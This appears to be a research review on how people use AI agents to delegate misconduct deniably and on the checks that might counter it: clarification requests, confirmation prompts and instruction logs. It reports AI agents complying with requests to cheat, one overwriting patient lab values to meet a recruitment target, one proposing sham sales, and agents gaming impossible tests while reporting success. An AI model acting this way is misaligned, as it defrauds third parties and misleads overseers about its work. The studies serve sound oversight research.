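# Clarification requests, confirmation prompts and instruction logs as checks on deniable delegation to AI agents

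## Deniable delegation and the three checks proposed against it

Deniable delegation is getting someone or something else to carry out misconduct while being able to claim that one did not ask for it. People have long done this through subordinates. AI agents, software systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, give them another way to do it that takes little effort.

Suppose that in the last week of September a sales manager, whose bonus depends on quarterly revenue, tells the company's invoicing agent to "get this quarter's number up". The agent can read the order book, issue invoices and email customers. It might invoice finished jobs that nobody had billed. It might also put September dates on invoices for goods that leave the warehouse in October, which records revenue in the wrong quarter. The manager collects the bonus if nobody notices the false dates, and if an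 auditor does notice, he can say that he only asked for a better number, which is consistent with his message.

The manager here is the principal, the person or organisation that gives an agent a task and gains from the result. The agent is the AI system that carries out the task, though in some of the experiments below a human does it. The delegation interface is the form in which the principal gives instructions: explicit rules, examples to copy, a goal setting such as a dial or a revenue target, or plain language. "Get this quarter's number up" is a plain-language instruction. It is also underspecified, because it leaves open something the agent must settle before it can act (which number, and by what means). Most managers who talk like this probably mean only that somebody should try harder. The phrase is therefore useful to a manager who means something worse, because an outsider cannot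 easily tell which meaning was intended.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) cites similar real cases. The US Justice Department sued RealPage over a rental-pricing algorithm whose marketing promised to pursue every chance of a higher price. The US Federal Trade Commission issued an order against Rytr, a review-writing tool, because it turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims, which users did not have to invent themselves. These cases do not show whether people ask for more dishonesty when the interface lets them be vague about it. Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments, published in *Nature*, largely to find out.

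The argument starts from moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Many people pass up profitable lies to avoid it. A principal who has to write out the lie as a rule feels roughly as much discomfort as when telling it in person, but may feel much less when setting a goal and letting the machine work out the method.

### The die-roll experiments

Participants did the die-roll task, a standard measure of cheating in behavioural economics. They see a die roll and report it, and are paid from one US cent for reporting a 1 to six cents for a 6, so they can earn more by lying. Behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. Here each participant reported the same ten rolls, shown on a computer screen. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Participants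 had less privacy than if they had rolled a real die, and less privacy tends to make people more honest.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 participants either to report die rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple machine agent through one of three interfaces. Rule-writers stated which number the agent should report for each face of the die. Other principals picked one of three example datasets to train the agent: one honest, one with occasional cheating, and one that reported a six every time. Goal-setters moved a dial with seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Study 2 (801 participants) repeated this but let people in the delegation groups report for themselves instead, and its delegation figures cover only those who chose to delegate.

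| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants, about | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the participant, no delegation | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Through explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Through a choice of training examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Through a goal setting | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The 15% figure depends on a strict scoring rule. Goal-setters counted as honest only if they chose the extreme "maximize accuracy" end, and all five settings in between counted as partial cheating. Someone who moved the dial one notch because some balance seemed sensible was therefore scored as a partial cheat. However, the main results held when Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis on the size of the reported rolls, and when they relabelled the two ends as not prioritising profit at all and fully prioritising it. Between a third and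 a half of the dishonest goal-setters cheated to the fullest extent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study.

The researchers were surprised that honesty fell from 95% among people who reported for themselves to 75% among rule-writers. A principal who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has no deniability, but a quarter of principals still cheated. Something about delegating reduces honesty even when the instruction is explicit. So if a check only forced vague principals to be explicit, and worked as well as the rule-writing interface did, one would expect cheating to fall from about 85% to about 25%, not to the 5% seen among people who report for themselves.

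Two other results fit poorly with the idea that people seek out deniability. The researchers predicted that more people in Study 2 would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. People seem to use moral wiggle room when it is available, which is a weaker claim than that they seek it out. The researchers also asked participants about guilt, responsibility and similar feelings after each study, but could make no clear sense of the answers. Moral cost is therefore inferred from what people did, and these experiments have not shown it in what people reported feeling.

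Most people now instruct AI agents in plain language, as the sales manager did. In Study 3, 390 principals wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot, and then stated what they had meant the agent to report. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, close to the rate among rule-writers and far below the rate among goal-setters. The moral-cost account would predict a higher rate, since plain language allows as much vagueness as a dial does. The rate may be low partly because principals understated what they wanted. Independent human raters judged 40% of the same instructions dishonest, and nearly all of the difference between the two figures came from requests for partial cheating.

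Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes instructions that study participants gave an AI agent. One wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another told the agent to do what it thought right, then added, "But if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." The behavioural economist Agne Kajackaite, who took no part in the study, told the magazine that lying normally damages a person's self-image, but that the damage may be smaller for someone who only nudges another party to lie.

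Principals did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from people. In the die-roll task, instructions for humans and chatbots did not detectably differ. In Study 4, which used a tax game, principals intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

### What agents did with the instructions

The larger difference between humans and machines was in compliance. Köbis and colleagues gave the principals' instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 human agents, who earned a bonus for matching what the principal intended. When the principal wanted full cheating, 42% of the human agents' responses complied, compared with 93% of GPT-4's, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

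The tax game was closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare it and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When principals asked for full evasion, human agents complied 26% of the time and the machine 61%. In the accepted manuscript, Köbis and colleagues report that human and machine agents each declared the whole income in response to 35% of these requests. Human agents declared only part of the income in the remaining 39% of cases, compared with 4% for the machine. Human agents' unease may therefore reduce the amount evaded even when it does not prevent evasion.

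The researchers tested whether telling the agent not to cheat would work, using three messages on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, one pointed out that misreporting the die is dishonest, and one was a flat prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the principal's message. Without any of these messages, Llama complied with 79% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three models complied with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest under all six combinations of message and placement. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama still cheated in most cases under five of the combinations and stopped only when the flat prohibition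 came at the end of the principal's message. The messages worked somewhat better in the tax game, where the same prohibition in the same place also worked best.

A principal who hopes for cheating will not type a ban on it into the request, as Köbis and colleagues point out. An employer could automatically add a ban to the end of every request, such as a rule telling the invoicing agent not to date an invoice before shipment. But the employer would have to think of each kind of misconduct in advance, and the researchers judge this approach the hardest to scale.

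The four models are now old, and newer ones differ widely. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 more recent models in 40 scenarios where a performance target clashed with an ethical, legal or safety rule the agent had been given. In one, a recruiting agent for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day and found only 30. The model Minimax-M2.7 decided without evidence that 25 other patients' laboratory values were data-entry errors, and overwrote them so that the patients qualified. Each scenario came in two wordings, one that demanded the result and one that only made clear how much depended on it. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 committed violations in 62.8% of its runs. For a principal who wants deniability, the comparison between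 the wordings matters most, and the softer wording did little to reduce violations. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 25.0% of runs under the softer wording and 17.5% under the outright demand, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 45.0% and 42.5%. Li and colleagues built some scenarios with deliberate loopholes and used other models as judges, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of violation rates in deployment.

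A revenue target, which is roughly what the sales manager set, had a similar effect in a simulated coffee trade. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run competing firms and gave two roasters the same target. Although nobody had mentioned sham sales to either agent, GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal when it ran the rival, but other models often accepted.

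The principal may also never learn what method the agent used, which makes it even easier to plead ignorance. An agent that cheats can report "all tests pass", which is literally true but hides how it passed them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested agents on coding tasks that a contradictory test had made impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238. Three other models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those cases (27%).

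So a principal can get very different conduct from the same instruction depending on the model, and may be able to choose the model. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals preferred agents with a dishonest record. This is a reason not to rely only on the agent's refusals, and to look for checks that act on the principal.

### The three checks

Köbis and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid interfaces that make it easier for principals to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret them. In *Tempted to cheat*, an interview with two of the researchers published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Nils Köbis goes further and calls for mandatory design standards, including transparent delegation logs and limits on vague, goal-only instructions in fields such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement. A blanket ban on vague instructions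 would make agents much less useful, since much of their value comes from not having to spell everything out. The three checks below still allow the principal to start with a vague instruction.

A clarification request is a question the agent asks the principal before acting, about what the principal wants or allows. The invoicing agent might ask, "Do you mean revenue or cash collected? And may I date invoices in September for goods that ship in October?" The manager then has to say yes, say no, or visibly avoid the question. If he says yes, he has in effect moved from the goal-setting interface to the rule-writing one. The check depends on the agent noticing the ambiguity that matters. There is some reason to hope it will, since Li and colleagues found that models often judged their own conduct unethical when asked about it later. But a model that recognises a problem when asked afterwards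 may not raise it beforehand, and the manager can always answer "use your judgement".

A confirmation prompt comes later, when the agent has a plan, and asks the principal to approve a particular action before the agent carries it out. It might read: "Issue 14 invoices dated 30 September for goods that ship on 6 October, total $212,000. Approve?" The manager does not have to describe the action himself, but he does have to approve a description that he cannot afterwards claim was about something else. The check depends on how concrete that description is, since "Apply quarter-end optimisations?" would leave him about as much deniability as he started with. Köbis mentions follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann in which people misused a setting less when its label was "maximize cheating" than when it was "maximize profit". The principal also has to read the prompt, and people stop doing so reliably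 when an agent sends them dozens a day.

An instruction log is a stored record of what the principal asked, answered and approved, and of what the agent then did. AI agents make such a record easy to keep, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people. Unlike a question or a prompt, a log need not interrupt anyone. However, an instruction that was vague when given is just as vague in the log. Zoe Rahwan, the other researcher in the interview, notes that an audit log might contain the words "maximize my profit" without showing whether they were an innocent goal or a veiled command to cheat. An auditor reading the sales manager's log would face the same difficulty, unless a clarification request or a confirmation prompt had added something more definite.

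### The principal's choice

A simple calculation helps to keep apart the ways in which these checks might work. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a result from any of the studies. Misconduct through an agent pays for the principal if

G > M + (p × a × F)

where G is the expected gain, M the moral cost in money terms, p the chance that someone discovers the misconduct, a the attribution, meaning the chance that discovered misconduct is traced to the principal as something he or she wanted, and F the penalty that follows.

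Suppose the sales manager stands to gain $10,000 but would lose $100,000 in salary and prospects if the company concluded that he had wanted the early-dated invoices.

| Situation | M | p | a | Total cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $2,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Log of the vague instruction only | $2,000 | 0.3 | 0.15 | $6,500 | Yes |
| Clarification request, answered plainly, no record kept | $6,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $8,000 | Yes |
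| Confirmation prompt naming the invoices, approval logged | $6,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | $30,000 | No |

A clarification request should mainly raise *M*, because the manager has to say what he would rather leave unsaid. It raises *a* only if someone keeps the answer. A confirmation prompt should also raise *M*, because the manager sees in plain words what he is agreeing to, and it should raise *a* once there is a record of his approval. An instruction log should raise *a*, and perhaps *p*, since an auditor has more to search. It does not directly affect *M*, unless knowing he is being recorded makes the manager uncomfortable.

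Because p, a and F multiply, a check on attribution does little when discovery is unlikely. With p at 0.02 instead of 0.3, the logged approval in the last row would cost the manager only $7,600, and the scheme would be profitable again. But moral cost applies whether or not anyone looks. The agent's willingness to comply affects G. At the compliance rates from the die-roll task, a $10,000 bonus has an expected value of $9,300 through a machine and $4,200 through a human bookkeeper, before any costs are subtracted.

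The experiments bear mainly on M, the moral cost of cheating. In the die-roll task, pay depended on the reported roll and the rules set no fine for a false report, so the second term was close to zero and almost all of the fall in honesty from 95% to 15% has to come from M. A gain of at most 25 cents was nearly always too small to outweigh M for people who reported their own rolls, but it was enough for most goal-setters. That is good evidence that the interface can change the moral cost of cheating, at least when the stakes are a few cents. The experiments provide no evidence about discovery, attribution and penalties, the terms on which a log chiefly relies.

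## Clarification requests: when an agent asks what the principal wants

A clarification request can check deniable delegation only if the agent asks about the part of the instruction that matters. Methods for asking are designed mostly for honest users who left out a detail, and such users are common. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first and final wording of 203 questions that three junior researchers had revised during two weeks of conversations with an AI research assistant. The final wording added information in 176 cases. An agent that took vagueness as a sign of bad faith would nearly always be wrong, and one that queried every vague instruction would soon annoy its users.

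### Noticing the gap

An agent has to notice that something is missing before it can ask about it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent reports two numbers at every step. Action confidence is its estimate that the next step moves the task forward. Request uncertainty is its estimate of how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). When request uncertainty reaches a set threshold, the software replaces the planned action with a question. A single confidence number would not separate two reasons for hesitating. An agent shopping for a shirt may hesitate because forty shirts fit the description or because the user never gave a size, and a question helps only with the missing size.

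Matsnev tested the method on household tasks, half of which lacked a needed detail. Averaged over five models, its F1 score was 73% higher than that of a method that uses a single confidence number. F1 falls both when the agent misses a gap and when it asks needlessly. The method still applies its threshold to the model's own estimate, though, and Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident.

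Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave the incomplete questions to three deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. For three of the four kinds of omission, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent had noticed nothing, perhaps because the agents only noticed the serious gaps.

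### Asking or guessing

A question also has a price. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a study from the company Scale AI, count the interruption, the delay while work waits for a reply, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. An ideal agent, they write, asks when the expected value of the information exceeds these costs. As a formula:

ask if (expected loss if the agent acts now) − (expected loss if it acts after the answer) > cost of interrupting

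Suppose a manager tells the invoicing agent to "get this quarter's number up". The agent sees a 50% chance that he wants it to bill finished jobs, a 30% chance that he wants it to offer discounts to customers who order before the month ends, and a 20% chance that he wants it to give October shipments September dates. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that he wants exactly one of these, that a wrong guess costs him $200 in wasted work, and that an interruption costs him $15.

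If the agent acts at once, it bills the finished jobs and is wrong half the time, for an expected loss of $100. If it first asks, "Should I bill the finished jobs?", the answer is yes half the time and the loss is zero. Otherwise it guesses that the principal meant discounts and is wrong 40% of the time, for an expected loss of $80. Asking therefore lowers the overall expected loss from $100 to $40, a saving well above the $15 it costs to ask.

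Methods based on information gain measure the uncertainty directly and need no dollar figures. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define the expected information gain of a question as

I(G; A | Q, x) = E[ H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A) ]

where G is the user's goal, Q the question, A the answer and x everything the agent has seen so far. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is zero when one goal is certain and one bit when two goals are equally likely. E averages over the answers the user might give. The manager's three possible goals carry 1.49 bits. Asking about the finished jobs leaves either nothing or 0.97 bits, about 0.49 on average, so the question gains one bit.

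| Question | Loss avoided | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I bill the finished jobs?" | $60 | 1.00 bit |
| "May I date October shipments in September?" | $40 | 0.72 bits |

Under both measures, an agent that could ask only one question would ask about the finished jobs, although only the September dates could get anybody into trouble.

Nobody can compute this formula over every goal a real user might have, so Deng and colleagues train a small model to approximate it. During training they know the user's true goal. After each question and answer, they reward the model based on how much the exchange raised the probability it assigns to that goal, with no reward when it stays silent. On simulated retail and airline tasks, agents succeeded 17.8% of the time with the trained model's help and 15.4% without it. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that a judge rated highly,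 success fell to 13.2%.

Their trained model also steps in only after the agent has made a tool call and seen the result. That works when a shop assistant's search finds nothing. But an invoice with a false date goes through without an error, so the result would not prompt a question, and by then the agent has already issued it.

The principal can also change how much weight the agent gives to the burden of interrupting. Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and counted its questions over 300 runs. It asked 186 questions with no note, 266 when the note described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when the note described a very busy user whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The sales manager could therefore remove about a third of the questions with a sentence that any busy person might write.

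### Wording the question and using the answer

A good clarifying question asks for information that matters to the task and that the user can supply. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both requirements in software repair. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but helps little, while a question about the internal state of a cache manager may be useful, but most users couldn't answer it. The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could observe. The researchers trained a small model to meet both requirements, and it matched GPT-5's success rate while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. A model that had read the full problem description simulated the users, so real users may do better or worse.

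Asking questions the principal can answer also helps limit deniability. A principal can honestly say he does not know the answer to a question about revenue-recognition policy, but not to "May I put a September date on goods that leave in October?"

Pu and colleagues had a model review the questions that agents asked. The most common fault was the compound question, which combines several requests. With an honest user, this makes the exchange somewhat less clear, but it lets an evasive user answer one request and ignore the others. The invoicing agent described earlier asked the manager whether he meant revenue or cash and whether it might use September dates. He could reply "revenue, thanks" and not address the dates. To get a usable answer about the dates, the agent should ask about them separately.

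The agent then has to use the answers it gets, and current agents do this imperfectly. Pu and colleagues took tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete when fully specified and removed one or two details from each. Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the altered tasks without help and 78% when it could question a simulated user. A reviewing model flagged misread answers in 8% to 30% of the runs with questions, depending on the agent.

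### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the kinds of missing information more cleanly than most studies do. It presents 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, each in one complete version and six incomplete ones. In each incomplete version, either the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (limits and permissions) were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and manages its tools, for 20,160 runs in total. Any questions the agents asked went unanswered.

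| What the instruction left out | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when missing | Completed within the rules when missing | Estimate if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 13.2% | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A limit or permission | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column replaces each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the agent gets a full answer and uses it well.

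The zero in the bottom row is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the complete rules, including rules the agent had never seen, and an agent cannot fairly be blamed for breaking a ban that nobody mentioned. The rate at which agents asked for clarification is more informative. Agents that did not know what to produce asked in about a third of runs, but agents that did not know what they were allowed to do asked in only about one run in twenty. The latter finished the work as often as agents with the complete rules (77.5% of runs against 77.0%), so the missing limit did not impede them.

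The few questions agents asked did little to restrain them. When a limit was missing, only 4.9% of runs contained a question. According to the published figures, if those runs had complied as often as fully specified runs, overall compliance would have been 4.7 percentage points higher. Nearly all of them must therefore have broken the missing limit, either before the question or after it went unanswered. Some of the questions may have been about something other than the limit.

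Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, study the same problem by looking at harm. They built 69 maintenance tasks for software infrastructure, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, each modelled on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the intended action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or production system. The agents ran with approval prompts switched off.

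Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not noticeably more often when a mistake would do more damage. Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked most, did so in 42.0% of runs when the damage would stay contained and 47.1% when it would not. Across all five combinations of model and harness, agents went ahead in 65.5% of contained cases and 64.0% of dangerous ones. Ji and colleagues explain this by saying that agents ask when they can see which fact is missing. An agent that cannot tell which of four branches to delete can list the four and ask, but a dangerous command with a clear target gives it nothing obvious to ask about. When agents went ahead with the vaguest targets, they acted on a wrong one 75.1% of the time, against 9.6% for the clearest.

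How often agents asked depended heavily on the model and harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% in its maker's harness but 10.5% in OpenCode. Most of these models are small, and newer ones may ask more. Huang and colleagues tested newer models and also found that the rate varied by harness, with one asking in 26.6% of incomplete tasks and the other three in 8.5% to 10.7%. Pu and colleagues gave their agents a dedicated tool for asking, which GPT-5.2 used in 81% to 97% of runs across three benchmarks and Gemini 3 Flash used in 0% to 50%. However, the details Pu and colleagues removed were ones such as thresholds and file locations, not permissions. The sales manager, who names the target but doesn't say what is allowed, leaves out the kind of information agents ask about least.

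### When the agent already knows what is wanted

A more basic problem is that the rules for asking make an agent ask when it is unsure what the principal wants, and in deniable delegation it may be fairly sure. Suppose that in June the manager gave the same instruction, the agent dated some July shipments in June, and the manager thanked it warmly. In September the agent puts the chance that he wants early dates at 95%. The expected loss from acting on that guess is now 5% of $200, or $10, less than the $15 cost of interrupting him. Asking about the dates would yield only 0.29 bits of information. By either measure the agent should go ahead, and the better it understands the manager's hints, the less often it will ask him to spell them out.

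Training can discourage an agent from asking about hints at misconduct. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained question-answering models with a bonus for asking when a label marked the question as ambiguous and an equal penalty for asking when the label marked it as clear. This was reasonable, because when they only prompted a model to decide for itself, it asked about 41% of the clear questions and 33% of the ambiguous ones. But a broad hint at misconduct can be perfectly clear, and a model trained this way on instructions like the manager's would learn not to ask about it.

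The loss in the rule is also the principal's loss. Early-dated invoices mislead the company's owners and lenders, whose losses appear nowhere in the calculation. A rule meant to check deniability would have to add them:

ask if (loss avoided for the principal) + (q × r × W) > cost of interrupting

Here *q* is the chance that the act is wrongful, *W* is the harm it would do to others, and *r* is the chance that the principal drops the idea when asked about it plainly. If *q* is 0.8, *W* is $50,000 and *r* is only 0.05, the added term is $2,000, and the agent should ask even though it already knows the answer, so that the manager has to say it.

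Asking makes sense when an act's legitimacy depends on something the agent cannot see. For example, accounting rules sometimes allow a seller to book revenue before shipment, such as when the customer has asked the seller to hold the goods. If the agent is sure that an act is fraud, it should decline, because a manager's approval would not make the act acceptable. A question can also suggest misconduct to a manager who had not thought of it. If the agent offers improper early dates as an option, it has helped him toward that misconduct.

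The extra term requires a judgement of *q* and *W*, which the principal should not make. Designers could leave that judgement to the agent or put the trigger for asking outside it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a separate check that examines each tool call before it runs. The check looks for evidence to support the choice of tool, the values the agent filled in, and the agent's reading of the request. It draws this evidence from the user's request, the tool's documentation and the record of earlier steps. If the evidence allows several readings, the check can block the call and ask the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells the agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays them when it should have listed them and asked.

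An agent that asks itself whether it knows what the sales manager wants may well conclude that it does, but a check that looks for words of his that support a September date will find none. When she and colleagues compared their check with a model that simply judged each call, the share of unsupported calls that were let through fell from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. They designed the check for agents that misunderstand honest users, and it does not test whether an act is wrong. The manager could get past it by writing "use September dates", but his instruction would then be in writing. The check is weaker against precedent, because the framework allows designers to add long-term memory to the evidence, and the manager's thanks in June would then support the September dates.

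None of these clarification studies tested whether a question makes a principal drop a dishonest request, because none put questions to real principals who stood to gain from a lie. The value of *r* is therefore unknown. Designers need it to know whether asking reduces misconduct, but not to decide whether an agent should ask about a grave act, since even a small *r* justifies a $15 interruption.

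The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Köbis and colleagues, in which people who wrote rules were far more honest than people who set goals. The comparison is loose because the rule-writers had never been offered the vaguer option of setting a goal. Someone who has already set the dial to profit may feel committed to that choice, and answering "yes" to a clarification request takes less effort, and perhaps less nerve, than writing out a false report.

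An experiment could test this cheaply. After a participant in the die-roll task sets the dial, the agent could ask, "Should I report higher numbers than the ones you rolled?" Participants could answer yes, no or "you decide", and the researchers could compare their honesty with that of people who were never asked. Many participants might well pick "you decide".

### Answers that decide nothing

"Use your judgement" returns the choice to the agent and appears to give permission. The reply is so ordinary that Pu and colleagues built it into their simulated user, which gives it whenever the agent asks about anything other than the information they had removed. This does no harm in a benchmark, but when the sales manager gives the same reply, the agent's question no longer works as a check, because he can still say later that he never asked for false dates.

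Silence has the same effect if the agent treats it as permission to proceed. An agent can deal with both by saying in its question what it will do if it gets no clear answer: "I will date each invoice on the day the goods ship, unless you tell me otherwise and say why." If the manager then says nothing, or says "whatever you think best", the agent uses the correct dates, and the manager has to ask explicitly if he wants false ones.

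This default can produce the wrong result when the principal is honest and simply away from his desk. A customer may really have asked the company to hold finished goods, in which case the revenue will appear in the wrong quarter. That error is tolerable because the accounts can be corrected later. But when an agent is managing a failing server, doing nothing may be the more dangerous choice, so a designer would have to pick the default case by case.

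An evasive answer can still count against the principal if someone keeps a record of it. If the question named the practice, the reply "use your judgement" shows that the manager knew about it and did not object, which raises attribution in the earlier calculation. The same reply to a vague question shows very little.

### Stating a purpose beforehand

Hospitals sometimes question staff even when it is clear what they want. Many electronic record systems restrict certain patients' files, such as those of colleagues or well-known people. A nurse who tries to open one sees a warning and has to give a reason, and the system then opens the file and marks the access for review. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass". They do not lock the files completely because a nurse may need one immediately in an emergency.

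The system asks the nurse for a reason because of the kind of record requested, even though it knows exactly which file the nurse wants. An employer could apply the same rule to its agents' actions. Any invoice dated before shipment would need a reason from the principal, however sure the agent was that the principal wanted it. "The customer asked us to hold the goods" would be acceptable, and an auditor could check it by calling the customer. "Use your judgement" would not count as a reason. A manager with no acceptable reason would have to drop the scheme or write a false statement about a particular customer, which is harder to explain away than a request for a better number.

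The employer has to list in advance the kinds of action the agent must ask about, which is also a difficulty with bans. But this list can be broader than a list of bans, because an honest principal can answer an unnecessary question in one sentence, whereas a ban stops legitimate work. It could cover any change to a date or amount on a financial record, or any action that nobody can undo. Ji and colleagues recommend something close to this for infrastructure. They would require confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching commands and have the operating system beneath the agent block such commands until someone outside approves. A rule enforced by the operating system still applies if the principal picks a model that seldom asks, or tells it that he is busy.

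Requiring a reason is a useful check only if people think about what they enter and someone reviews it. If the form accepts "month-end" or "patient care", people will type that, and a drop-down menu of approved reasons gives them a ready-made excuse. If the form comes up forty times a day, people will stop thinking about what they enter, as also happens with confirmation prompts. Designers can ask for a fact that somebody else could confirm, such as a customer's name or an order number, so that a reviewer could detect a false answer. But most companies have not yet given anyone the job of reviewing these reasons.

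## Confirmation prompts: what wording changes people's choices

How well a confirmation prompt works depends on how concretely it describes the planned act, but a description can be concrete in several ways. For the sales manager's early-dated invoices, the prompt could state the amount of money, the method (a September date on goods that ship in October), the people who would be misled, or the moral name for the act, "false invoice." Including all four would make the prompt longer, so it helps to know which ones change people's choices.

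### A preview and a label

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, started from the goal-setting dial that had produced the most cheating in the die-roll experiments. They suspected two causes and tested them separately. The dial did not show what the machine would do, so people could ask for profit without knowing which false reports would follow. Its label, "maximize profit", also sounded harmless, since there seems little wrong with earning more in a paid online study.

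The analysis covered 788 people recruited online. They played the same die-roll game, for pence instead of cents, and all had to delegate, using a slider with seven positions. The positions had fixed target totals of 35 (honest reporting), 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60 (ten sixes), and the algorithm changed randomly chosen rolls until the total matched the target.

Half the participants saw a preview before deciding and could try as many slider positions as they liked. The preview showed ten example rolls, what the algorithm would report for each at the current position, and both totals. Separately, half the participants had a slider that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and half had one that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating". This gives a 2 × 2 design. Each participant appears twice in the table below, once in the preview comparison and once in the label comparison.

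| Condition | Mean setting (1 = fully honest, 7 = full cheating) | Chose full honesty | Chose full cheating | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 4.09 | 22% | 24% | 48p |
| Preview | 4.28 | 20% | 27% | 49p |
| Labels "accuracy" and "profit" | 4.80 | 11% | 31% | 51p |
| Labels "honesty" and "cheating" | 3.56 | 30% | 20% | 46p |

The preview did not reduce cheating. Cheating was slightly higher with it, but the difference is well within chance (p = 0.29). The labels made a clear difference (p < 0.001), and the preview did not detectably change their effect. Under the moral labels, the average undeserved bonus fell by about a third, from 16p to 11p. Still, one person in five moved the slider all the way to "maximize cheating".

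Other measures collected by Engelmann and colleagues make it unlikely that people simply ignored the preview. People with the preview tried 7.5 slider positions on average, compared with 2.8 for people without it. After choosing a setting, everyone also predicted what the algorithm would report for ten example rolls, with a 20p bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. Those who had chosen full honesty predicted accurately. Those who had asked for cheating underestimated how much it would pay, and the more cheating they had asked for, the more they underestimated. The preview, which showed true and false numbers side by side, made their predictions more accurate, but people who saw it cheated as much as those who didn't.

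In the exit questionnaire, people who saw "accuracy" and "profit" rated a high setting as more acceptable than people who saw the moral labels did (3.89 against 3.26). They also rated themselves as more honest (4.32 against 3.85), even though they had cheated more. The moral labels therefore seem to have made it harder to cheat and still feel honest, which is close to what moral cost means, although ratings of guilt were low in every group and did not differ.

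The researchers changed both ends of the slider at once, so the results don't show whether "cheating" put people off or "honesty" attracted them. Participants predicted the payoff only for the setting they had chosen, and Engelmann and colleagues suspect that some cheats gave low predictions to justify themselves or keep some deniability. Participants may also have inferred from the labels what the experimenters thought of over-reporting. Someone who saw "maximize profit" could have believed that over-reporting was allowed, in which case part of the effect came from correcting a misunderstanding. Finally, participants chose a setting themselves, for at most 25p, whereas the sales manager would be approving a plan that follows from his earlier request.

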